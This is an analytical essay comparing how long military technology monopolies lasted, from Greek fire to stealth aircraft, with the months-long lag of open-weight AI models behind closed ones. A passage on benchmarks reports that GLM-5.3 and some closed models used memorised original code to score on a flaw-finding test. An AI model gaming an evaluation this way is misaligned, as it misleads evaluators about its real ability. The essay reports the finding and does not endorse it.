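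Knowledge has also moved from individuals into organisations. In the 1930s Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most famous designer, could understand a whole aircraft. In the 1970s he believed that the shape that became the F-117 would never fly, and it flew only because of software that dozens of people had spent more than twenty years developing. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector now takes only a fraction of the knowledge.

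The Gillis conclude that an imitator has to repeat much of the original trial and error, and so saves little. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which weakens the point a little, though nobody outside China knows what a J-20 costs. Their better example is the US Air Force's 2017 estimate that reopening the F-22 line, six years after it closed, would cost about $10 billion. That was a quarter of what the original aircraft had cost to buy, although some of the money would presumably have gone on new tools rather than on recovering lost skills.

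### Timing the dreadnought against the stealth fighter

The Gillis tested their argument on Germany's dreadnoughts and China's stealth fighter, choosing China because it should have had the easier task. The German economy grew by 88 per cent from 1890 to 1916, and China's by 3,092 per cent from 1991 to 2017. China also had access to stolen American designs and had many foreign partners. Yet by their count Germany caught up with Britain in three to five years, while China had not caught up with the United States after twenty. They take the hit rates at the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent for British shells and 2.3 per cent for German ones, as a sign that the two navies had similar technology.

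That comparison times Germany from the appearance of Dreadnought, but China from the start of its own programme, years before the F-22 entered service. The Gillis also count Germany as successful although its first dreadnoughts had old-fashioned piston engines, while they count the J-20's makeshift engines against China. Applying the same rules to both countries narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

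| How to count the lag | Germany | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gillis' count | 3 to 5 years | More than 20 years | 4 to 7 times |
| Leader's first in service to rival's first | 34 months | 141 months | 4 times |
| Leader's first in service to rival's first with the new type of engine | 68 months | At least 17 years | At least 3 times |

The German figure in the last row ends with Germany's first turbine battleship. The Chinese figure ends in 2023, when outside analysts reported J-20s flying with the more powerful engine designed for them. China has not said when squadrons received the engine.

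Innovators have slowed down as well. Britain took 23 months to get from the committee that designed Dreadnought to a ship in service, and the United States took about 20 years to develop the F-22. Germany's lag was about 1.5 times Britain's development time, while China's twelve-year lag was only about 0.6 times the American development time. Two cases are weak evidence, and Britain built Dreadnought unusually fast. But the cases suggest that rivals take longer to copy advanced weapons partly because everyone takes longer to make them, although a longer lag still gives the leader a longer military advantage.

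Robert Farley, who thought Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing parts, suggested in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that precision-guided weapons were the better modern parallel, and that China seemed to have mastered them more effectively than stealth. If he is right, the Gillis compared a weapon that was easy to copy with one that was hard to copy, and attributed the difference to changes over the century between them. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that American professors had been publishing technical work on stealth since the 1980s, yet the United States still had no rival in the field.

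Imitation was not easy for everyone in the past either. *Engines of Power* describes how Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but lacked the electrical industry to make full use of electrification. The Gillis point to Japan, which had mostly British-built warships in 1905 and by 1912–13 was commissioning battleships faster and larger than Britain's. But a British yard built *Kongō*, the first ship of Japan's new class, so Japan bought part of that success. Their later Japanese example, the F-2 fighter, is stronger. Japan produced it after decades of working with American firms, yet it was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

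### Objections about will and cheap weapons

Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded to the article in *Correspondence*, in the same journal, and the Gillis replied there. The Gillis told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that the objection they heard most often came from political scientists, who thought a sufficiently determined state could copy anything. They answered that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its best engines still exploded in ground tests. This is good evidence that spending cannot quickly produce experience, but weaker evidence about determination, because China had neglected its engine industry for decades before that.

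Gady raised a harder objection, that China could skip imitation and threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier with missiles costing around a million dollars each. Mauro Gilli replied that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so either it did not think its missiles were very effective or it was wasting money. But China may want missiles to keep American ships away and carriers for operations far from home.

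In the same interview, Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded, because drones were easy to counter, hard to build well and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Azerbaijan's drone war against Armenia began about a year and a half later. Gilli was partly right about countermeasures, but he did not anticipate Ukraine's drones, which are so cheap that an army can lose most of them and still benefit from using them.

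### What China has done since 2019

CNAS warned in 2019 that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match American military technology. Since then China has built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, fitted them with Chinese engines and begun fielding a second stealth fighter. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese J-10 fighters against India, and American officials told Reuters that the J-10s had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, one of them a French-made Rafale. The J-10 is not a stealth aircraft, so this was mainly a success for China's missiles and radars.

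Opinion pieces disagree about how far China's military has advanced. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities* claims that China has caught up with the West or passed it, while National Security Journal's *I Have Studied Fighter Jets for 3 Decades* criticises "shoddy workmanship" on the J-20. The second piece also argues that Chinese pilots have too little freedom to use such an aircraft well, an organisational problem that better engineering would not solve.

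The Gillis claimed that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply, not that it would fail. China's record since 2019 fits that claim, because China solved its engine problem late and at great expense. The record is less consistent with their expectation that the American advantage would endure. In December 2024 observers filmed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. The United States chose a builder for its own next fighter, the F-47, three months later, though it had flown a demonstrator by 2020. The next gap between the two countries could be short, and China might even be the one ahead.

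### What patents measure

One study seems to justify applying the civilian findings directly to weapons. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, collected about 17,700 inventions, some 2,100 of them military, patented between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organisations with the most military patents. He counted how often later patents cited each invention, adjusting for its breadth, its field and the number of countries in which its owner had filed.

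Schmid found that military patents received about 3 per cent fewer citations than civilian ones, a difference that could easily be chance (the plausible range is 11 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more). When he left out American patents, the gap grew to about 10 per cent but was still not statistically significant. Scholars had expected secrecy and export controls to slow the spread of military technology much more than that. Schmid suggests that military research may offset these barriers by producing an unusual number of widely useful technologies, such as semiconductors.

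But a patent citation shows only that a later inventor or a patent examiner listed the earlier invention as relevant. The later inventor may work for the same company and may be designing a civilian product. A weapon's patent can be cited even if nobody builds the weapon, and governments keep their most sensitive inventions out of the public record. Schmid's counts also cover only patents filed in the United States, Germany, Japan or Britain, or through the European and international systems, so they miss a Chinese company that files only in China. His study is good evidence that military knowledge feeds into other inventions about as readily as civilian knowledge does. It doesn't measure how soon a rival fields the weapon, and its five-year sample cannot show whether military technology is spreading faster than it used to.

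### Ideas, simple weapons and complex systems

Much of the disagreement goes away if ideas, simple weapons and complex systems are counted separately.

Ideas now spread almost at once unless someone keeps them secret. That is much faster than in the case of gunpowder, whose recipe took more than two centuries to reach Europe, but only a little faster than in 1903, when any naval officer could read about the all-big-gun battleship in an annual. Having the idea also does little to help a rival build the weapon. The Soviet Union had an early lead in the theory of stealth, but the United States built the first stealth aircraft.

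The time it takes to copy simple weapons has not clearly fallen. Germany fielded its own tank 18 months after Britain, and the Soviet Union was producing a copy of the Sidewinder missile about 16 months after its first use in combat. The United States took about three years to field a drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed after Russia began firing them at Ukraine. The bigger change is that more groups can obtain guided weapons. In the 1950s, only a superpower's design bureaus could copy a guided missile. Now the Houthis can fire Iranian anti-ship ballistic missiles, and Ukrainian workshops build guided weapons from commercial parts.

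Rivals take longer to match complex military systems than they did a century ago, as Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue. Complexity explains only part of the delay, because for long periods few rivals were seriously trying to catch up. Military technology could therefore spread faster again if more rich states start competing, even if the weapons keep getting harder to build.

A weapon can also become simpler to make. In 1972 only the United States could routinely hit a bridge with a guided bomb, and it needed specially equipped jets. By 2024 a Ukrainian volunteer could steer an explosive into a moving vehicle with a hobby drone and video goggles.

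## What is the base rate?

Two writers have tried to work out how long a technological lead typically lasts, but both worked from very few cases.

### Brow's three cases

Brow compared British early-warning radar, the American atomic bomb and American stealth aircraft. For each, he examined the political setting, the states' resources, how well they kept their secrets, and "systemic integration", meaning how well they fitted the technology into a strategy and an organisation. He estimated that the advantage lasted about nine months for radar, four years for the atomic bomb, nine months for the hydrogen bomb and nearly twenty years for stealth. He concludes that it depends, and admits that this answer is unsatisfying.

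Brow ranks integration and an unstable political setting above all other factors. He thinks leads are short when two great powers watch only each other, and longest when one great power has no match. But he has only one case for each arrangement: several powers in the 1930s, two after 1945 and one after 1991. Any other difference between radar and stealth would explain his cases equally well.

He also concludes that a state far below its rival on his index of national power will always cede the technological edge, but his own figures contradict this. In 1940 Germany scored 0.171 and Britain 0.094, yet he credits Britain with the advantage. In 1946 the Soviet Union scored 0.122, about a third of the American score at the end of the war, and it tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

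Brow's low ranking of secrecy is the most puzzling result. He writes that it adds only slightly to an advantage, because rivals will start work once they have seen a weapon used. But in his case studies he credits British secrecy with lengthening the radar lead, blames Soviet spies for considerably shortening the atomic one, and says that secrecy guaranteed the American lead in stealth until 1991. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, perfect secrecy would have made the 49-month gap between atomic tests a quarter to a half longer. Brow seems to have ranked the things that give a state an advantage in the first place. Secrecy matters more to how long the advantage lasts, which is the question he set out to answer.

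### Bostrom's six races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, and gives a very approximate gap between the leader and the nearest follower for each.

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
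| Multiple warheads | 60 |

From these he concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. The median is 20 months. (His table of dates gives 1953 for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but a gap of 36 months fits only the test of November 1955.)

Bostrom also thinks that gaps have narrowed over the centuries. China, for example, kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years. He expects a limit to how short the gaps can get, because even a project that watches the leader closely may need many months to switch to a better approach.

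The sample has two weaknesses. All six cases involve the same two countries in the same thirty years. They are also all races, so the list leaves out every technology that one side was slow to pursue, including quiet submarines and stealth aircraft, which gave the longest leads of the Cold War. Nobody seems to have raised this when Katja Grace (2014) summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group. In the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued instead that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or at most stay with one country or coalition during a war.

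### Seven more cases

France completed the first seagoing ironclad, Gloire, a wooden ship with iron plates on its sides, in August 1860. Britain had ordered HMS Warrior in 1859, before Gloire was launched, and commissioned it in August 1861. Warrior had an iron hull and was more than 50 percent larger. France's monopoly lasted twelve months, after which Britain was ahead.

In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille made a smokeless powder far stronger than black powder. It let soldiers shoot farther, without a cloud of smoke revealing their position. France adopted a rifle for it, the Lebel, in 1886, and Germany adopted its own smokeless-powder rifle in November 1888. Alfred Nobel had patented a different smokeless powder in 1887, so several countries were capable of developing the chemistry.

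Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres on 22 April 1915, and Britain released it at Loos on 25 September, five months later. Mustard gas was harder to manufacture. Germany first used it in July 1917, and France did not use it until June 1918.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957, and the United States followed on 31 January 1958. Neither satellite was a weapon. The United States first recovered film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviet Union did so 20 months later, in April 1962.

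The lead in intercontinental missiles also changed hands. The Soviet Union flew one successfully in August 1957, about 15 months before the first full-range American flight. But the United States had one in service in 1959, and Bostrom dates the Soviet deployment to four months later.

The monopoly on missile submarines is harder to date. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had a few diesel boats that had to surface before firing a ballistic missile. USS George Washington, which could fire 16 missiles from underwater, began its first patrol in November 1960. In 1963, about 30 months later, the Soviet navy accepted a missile that could be fired from underwater, but it did not have a comparable 16-missile boat until November 1967.

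Multiple warheads, which a single missile can send to separate targets, entered American service in June 1970 and Soviet service in 1975.

### Twenty-five monopolies

The next table combines these seven cases with those from earlier periods. It includes a weapon only if a rival could plausibly have met the leader in war, which leaves out the Portuguese guns that Japanese smiths copied. It also leaves out weapons that two rivals fielded at about the same time, such as the jet fighter. The lags are measured between fielding dates, except that the hydrogen bomb is dated by tests and the satellite by launches. A plus sign marks a censored case.

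| Weapon | Leader | First rival | Lag in months | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-homing torpedo, 1943 | Germany | United States | 2 | Fair |
| Radar-jamming foil, 1943 | Britain | Germany | 3 | Good |
| Satellite, 1957 | Soviet Union | United States | 4 | Good, but not a weapon |
| Intercontinental missile, 1959 | United States | Soviet Union | 4 | Fair: order reversed in tests |
| Poison gas, 1915 | Germany | Britain | 5 | Good |
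| Magnetic mine, 1939 | Germany | Britain | 7 | Fair: Britain had a crude one in 1918 |
| Radar-directed air defence, 1940 | Britain | Germany | 9 | Weak: Brow's rough figure |
| Seagoing ironclad, 1860 | France | Britain | 12 | Good |
| Tank, 1916 | Britain | Germany | 18 | Good |
| Smokeless-powder rifle, 1886 | France | Germany | 24 | Fair: dates of adoption, not issue |
| Missiles fired from underwater, 1960 | United States | Soviet Union | 30 | Fair: depends on definition |
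| Dreadnought, 1906 | Britain | Germany | 34 | Good |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | United States | Soviet Union | 37 | Fair: 9 by another count |
| Aircraft carrier, 1918 | Britain | United States | 42 | Fair: depends on definition |
| Heat-seeking missile, 1956 | United States | Soviet Union | 43 | Fair |
| B-29 bomber, 1944 | United States | Soviet Union | 54 | Fair: 48 to 60 |
| Multiple warheads, 1970 | United States | Soviet Union | 60 | Good |
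| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States | Soviet Union | 76 | Fair: 49 to the first test |
| Laser-guided bomb, 1968 | United States | Soviet Union | 84 | Weak: Soviet date is approximate |
| Quiet nuclear submarine, 1961 | United States | Soviet Union | 204 | Good |
| Worldwide strike network, 2003 | United States | None | 276+ | Fair |
| Stealth aircraft, 1983 | United States | China | 407 | Good |
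| Nuclear-powered carrier, 1961 | United States | None | 778+ | Good |
| Gunpowder bombs, 1044 | Song China | Jin | 984 | Weak |
| Greek fire, about 673 | Byzantium | None proved | 6,000+ | Weak |

The median duration in the table is 37 months, and the range is from two months to more than five centuries. These figures are calculated from the table and are not published estimates. The 22 monopolies known to have ended lasted about eight years on average, but that average is of little use because most of it comes from the Song bombs and stealth.

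The median depends a good deal on which dates one accepts. It is 16 months with the shortest defensible lag in every case (for example, nine months for the hydrogen bomb, or twelve years for stealth counted from the F-22) and 60 months with the longest. The sample therefore supports a range of one to five years much better than it supports 37 months.

### Counting the monopolies that have not ended

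Three of the 25 cases are censored. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It gives S(t), the share of monopolies expected to last longer than a time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

The product covers every time up to t at which a monopoly ended. At each of these times, d is the number of monopolies that ended and n is the number that were still running and under observation just before. A censored case counts in n until observation of it stops, and it never counts in d.

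All 25 monopolies lasted at least two months. One ended at two months, so S falls to 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. At three months one of the remaining 24 ended, so S falls to 0.96 × (1 − 1/24), or 0.92. At four months two of the remaining 23 ended, which lowers S to 0.84. S first falls below one half at 37 months, when it drops from 0.52 to 0.48, so the Kaplan-Meier median is also 37 months.

The censored cases only start to matter after that. S is 0.20 after the quiet submarine monopoly ends at 204 months. The worldwide strike network leaves the sample at 276 months without changing S. When stealth ends at 407 months, four monopolies are still under observation, so S falls by a quarter, to 0.15. If the network were counted as ending today, S would fall to 0.12 instead. Dropping all three censored cases makes a bigger difference. The median falls to 32 months, and the share of monopolies lasting more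 than seven years falls from 24 to 14 per cent.

The same method works on parts of the sample. Restricting it to great-power rivals removes the Song bombs, because the Jurchen who copied them had no state of their own until 1115, and the American strike network, because the United States had no equal when the network appeared in 2003. It also means that stealth and the nuclear-powered carrier are censored in December 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. The Soviet collapse, like the Armistice in the tank's case, may not be independent of the monopolies, because the cost of the arms competition may have helped to cause it. Restricting the sample to cases since 1850 removes only Greek fire and the Song bombs.

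| Sample | Cases | Median in months | Lasting over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 37 | 68% | 32% | 24% |
| Great-power rivals only | 23 | 34 | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| Since 1850 only | 23 | 34 | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| Began during a world war | 9 | 9 | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| Began at any other time | 16 | 43 to 60 | 81% | 44% | 38% |

Limiting the sample to great powers or to modern cases barely changes the median, though it cuts the share of very long monopolies. Whether the monopoly began during a world war matters far more. Those that did were typically shorter, because an army at war sees a new weapon as soon as the enemy uses it, can often capture one, and has a strong reason to copy it quickly. At least when the other side is a great power, this doesn't fit Christiano's suggestion that a technology stays with one side during war.

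War may not be the whole explanation, since armies in a hurry also favour weapons that are quick to build. Foil strips and chlorine are simple, while the B-29 and the atomic bomb, the most complex weapons of the Second World War, had the two longest lags in the wartime group.

The world wars also make it harder to test Bostrom's idea that gaps are narrowing. The eleven monopolies that began between 1850 and the summer of 1945 lasted a median of 12 months, and the twelve that began later lasted a median of 60 to 76. This increase fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, but the wars may explain part of it, because eight of the eleven earlier monopolies began during a world war. The other three, the ironclad, the smokeless-powder rifle and the dreadnought, lasted 12, 24 and 34 months. All three were shorter than the later median, but three cases are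 too few to show that monopolies have grown longer apart from the effect of the wars.

### Four biases

Historians write about weapons that became famous. An improvement that the enemy copied within weeks may get a line in a regimental history or no mention at all. If ten such forgotten weapons each gave a monopoly of less than a year, adding them to the sample would cut the median from 37 months to 12.

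Some long monopolies are probably missing too, because their owners never revealed them. Bostrom gives an example from outside weaponry. In the early 1970s, cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, and the agency's earlier work became public only years later. But outsiders have more time to notice a long monopoly, so most of the missing cases are probably short.

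The median is also too long for predicting how long a monopoly the next invention will bring, because it leaves out simultaneous inventions, such as the jet fighter, which brought no monopoly. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating how long monopolies last. Counting five such inventions as zero months would lower the median to 27 months.

Several cases in the table, such as the dreadnought and the ironclad, were also nearly simultaneous, so their lags mostly measure who had the faster shipyards.

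The opposite error comes from weapons that rivals did not much want. Someone on the forum LessWrong hoped to find solid statistics on how common it is for one entity to have a three-year lead in technology. (In the table, 13 of the 25 monopolies lasted more than three years.) One reply warned that it is often hard to tell whether a project is far ahead or "off on a weird tangent". Its examples were American flights to the Moon, which rivals had little reason to match, and stealth aircraft. China has since built hundreds of stealth fighters, so stealth was not a tangent, but for many years few rivals were trying to match it.

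Quiet submarines, the strike network and nuclear-powered carriers also had long lags partly because rivals had other priorities. Without these three and stealth, the median is 30 months. Adding more weapons that rivals didn't want would raise the median. For example, the United States never built anything like the Alfa, the Soviet Union's very fast titanium submarine, but nobody calls that a fifty-year Soviet monopoly. If the table included five such weapons as monopolies that haven't ended, the median would be between 43 and 54 months.

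Finally, the cases are not independent. Ten of the 25 are contests between the United States and the Soviet Union, and some share hardware. For example, the rocket that launched the first satellite was also the first Soviet intercontinental missile. A country that was good at copying one American weapon was probably good at copying the next, for the same reasons.

Counting those ten contests as a single case, with their median of about 48 months, leaves 16 cases and an overall median of 29 months. This increases the uncertainty much more than it changes the median. If the 25 cases were an independent random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median would run from 12 to 76 months. With 16 cases, even a 92 per cent interval would run from nine months to more than 23 years.

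## Does AI software spread faster than weapons did?

Companies now give away AI models that match the best commercial models of two to eight months earlier. Only six of the 25 monopolies counted above ended within seven months, and the median lasted 37 months. AI models therefore spread faster than most weapons did. But to use a model on a large scale, a state also needs many chips and armed forces that know how to use the model, neither of which it can download.

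### What a rival needs

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. A developer makes the file by running huge amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips (pre-training), then trains the model further on particular kinds of task (post-training). To build an equally good model from scratch, a rival needs data, chips, electricity, skilled staff and the ideas behind the design. To gain military power from the model, the rival also needs an organisation that will use it.

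AI ideas and model weights take almost no effort to copy. Researchers publish ideas or take them to their next employer, and anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. By contrast, after Soviet engineers had drawn every part of the B-29, factories still had to build each Tu-4. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. China reportedly stole about 18 times as much data on American stealth fighters and other weapons, and still needed years to build its own.

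The other ingredients are harder to move. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, compares American and Chinese supplies of each. Companies in both countries pre-train on much the same public web pages, only about 1.1 per cent of which are in Chinese. Post-training data are scarcer, and Chinese companies still buy them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A few people who move can matter more than that share suggests, as Orban did for the Ottomans. Moonshot's chief executive is one of those who returned to China. Qian concludes that China is mainly short of advanced chips and memory.

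### Four ways to get a model

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The leader's own model | Chips to run it, and another theft for the next model |
| Downloading published weights | A model some months behind the best | Chips to run it |
| Distillation | A model that imitates the leader's answers | A model to train, chips, and access to the leader's model |
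| Independent training | A model its own engineers know how to improve | Everything |

Theft could give a rival the leader's model within days. Nobody has publicly shown that a government stole a leading company's model weights, though a successful thief would have reason to keep quiet. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone leaked them online about a week later.

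Outsiders get most of their model weights from developers who publish them. A state with no AI industry can download such an "open-weight" model on the same day as everyone else, but the developer decides whether to publish it. Alibaba, for example, has published many of its Qwen models but sold access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese companies are widely believed to have made much of their recent progress this way, though several deny it. Outsiders can't tell how much time distillation saved.

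A company that trains its own model can also save a lot of computation by going second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general ability, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the saving would be large even if that figure were several times too high. Part of the saving probably came from better training methods that OpenAI could use too, and part may have come from distillation. China seems to have saved far less by going second with its stealth fighter.

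### How long the lags are

Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. To measure how far open models lag behind them, researchers take an open model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between the two releases.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, with the Claude models of the American company Anthropic. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven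 months before it. AISI had earlier found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks, and because it can't tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to carry out a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underrated the open models, since it did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from them.

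The American government's counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old American model on hacking and a six-month-old one overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes several more estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's figure for GLM-5.2's successor. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index built to compare models over time.

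| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
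| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best available | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release |

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had come out. The figure at release is the one to compare with the fielding lags of weapons. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

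Epoch's estimate of four months is probably a little low. Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in Epoch's scores that spring, came out five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher. The margins of error are also wide. Kimi K2.6's runs from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's, though some of that error probably affects all the models alike.

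In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) writes that AI capabilities "spread like wildfire", citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A gap in scores doesn't translate directly into a time lag, and the lag has not kept shrinking since. Epoch put it at three months in late 2025 and four in early 2026.

These lags are short even by a strict standard. Germany ended the Allied monopoly on tanks with a few poor ones, but an AI lag ends only when an open model matches the quality of the leader's earlier model, which is closer to parity. The leaders also keep renewing their lead, which makes it more like Britain's series of bigger battleship guns than like Greek fire. No single company has held that lead for long. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of one another, and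 their scores on Epoch's index were within 1.4 points.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so a developer can train a model on similar questions or on the questions themselves. CAISI wrote a private test in which a model has to translate a program into another programming language. The leading American models were much further ahead on that test than on a public one.

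| Model | Public programming test (SWE-bench Verified) | CAISI's private programming test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI ran a private test and found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

The security company Irregular found a related problem in GLM-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model had to find flaws that testers had planted in public code, and in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, it drew on its memory of the original code. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it may inflate scores for open and closed models alike without changing the gap between them much.

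Kimi K3's results in July 2026 depended heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages, as judged on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on building attacks against the Chrome browser, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. CAISI warned that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was unusually uncertain because it came from that one 41-task benchmark. Jack Clark, who writes Import AI and co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks.

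The lag can differ several-fold even for the same model. By Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested Llama on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that it matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release.

Scores are also a poor guide to whether a model is useful for work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whose release alarmed American investors in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open models took until the summer of 2026 to become useful rivals, although R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index.

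All these lags are measured from the day a closed model went on sale. A developer may have used it privately for months before that, much as the US Air Force flew the F-117 for five years before admitting it existed.

### Copying the file and running it

Running a downloaded model requires hardware. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. If Kimi K3's weights take up one byte each, it would take about 20 of these chips just to hold one copy. At around $30,000 a chip, they would cost about $600,000, which a ministry or a large criminal gang could easily afford.

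The number of chips matters more when a state wants to run a model for its whole army or economy. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI and International Security* that the United States has more than five million AI chips. At 20 chips a copy, that would be enough to run 250,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, each answering many users at once. A rival with a tenth as many chips could run a tenth as many copies of the same model. It might then match the United States in quality but trail in quantity for years. The Allies had a similar advantage over Germany in 1918, when both sides had tanks but Germany had made only twenty.

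Quantity matters much less for hacking. At advertised prices, running AISI's simulated network attack with 100 million tokens (pieces of words) cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A thousand runs with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

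The compute barrier also falls over time. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. So a state that is short of chips can widely run models as good as last year's best, though not this year's.

### How leaders slow the copying

American export controls target advanced chips, which can't be copied as software can. Chinese companies have partly got around the controls by renting computers in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has now tightened the rules on such rentals, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by Huawei. These controls slow a rival's training and limit how many copies of a model it can run, but they can't stop anyone from downloading a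 model that already exists.

Companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic described new defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning steps, which rivals would most like to train on. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that these measures could widen the lag to nine months. The article supports this with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leading Claude model 65, but the firm had recently changed how it calculates that index. Raschka used another index from the same firm and found Kimi three months behind.

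Finally, developers can keep their models' strongest hacking abilities from the public. CAISI measured what American models could do by testing versions with some safeguards switched off, while the public gets versions with those safeguards on. The safeguards probably also slow distillation, because rivals can't train on attacks that a model refuses to write. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than at other tasks.

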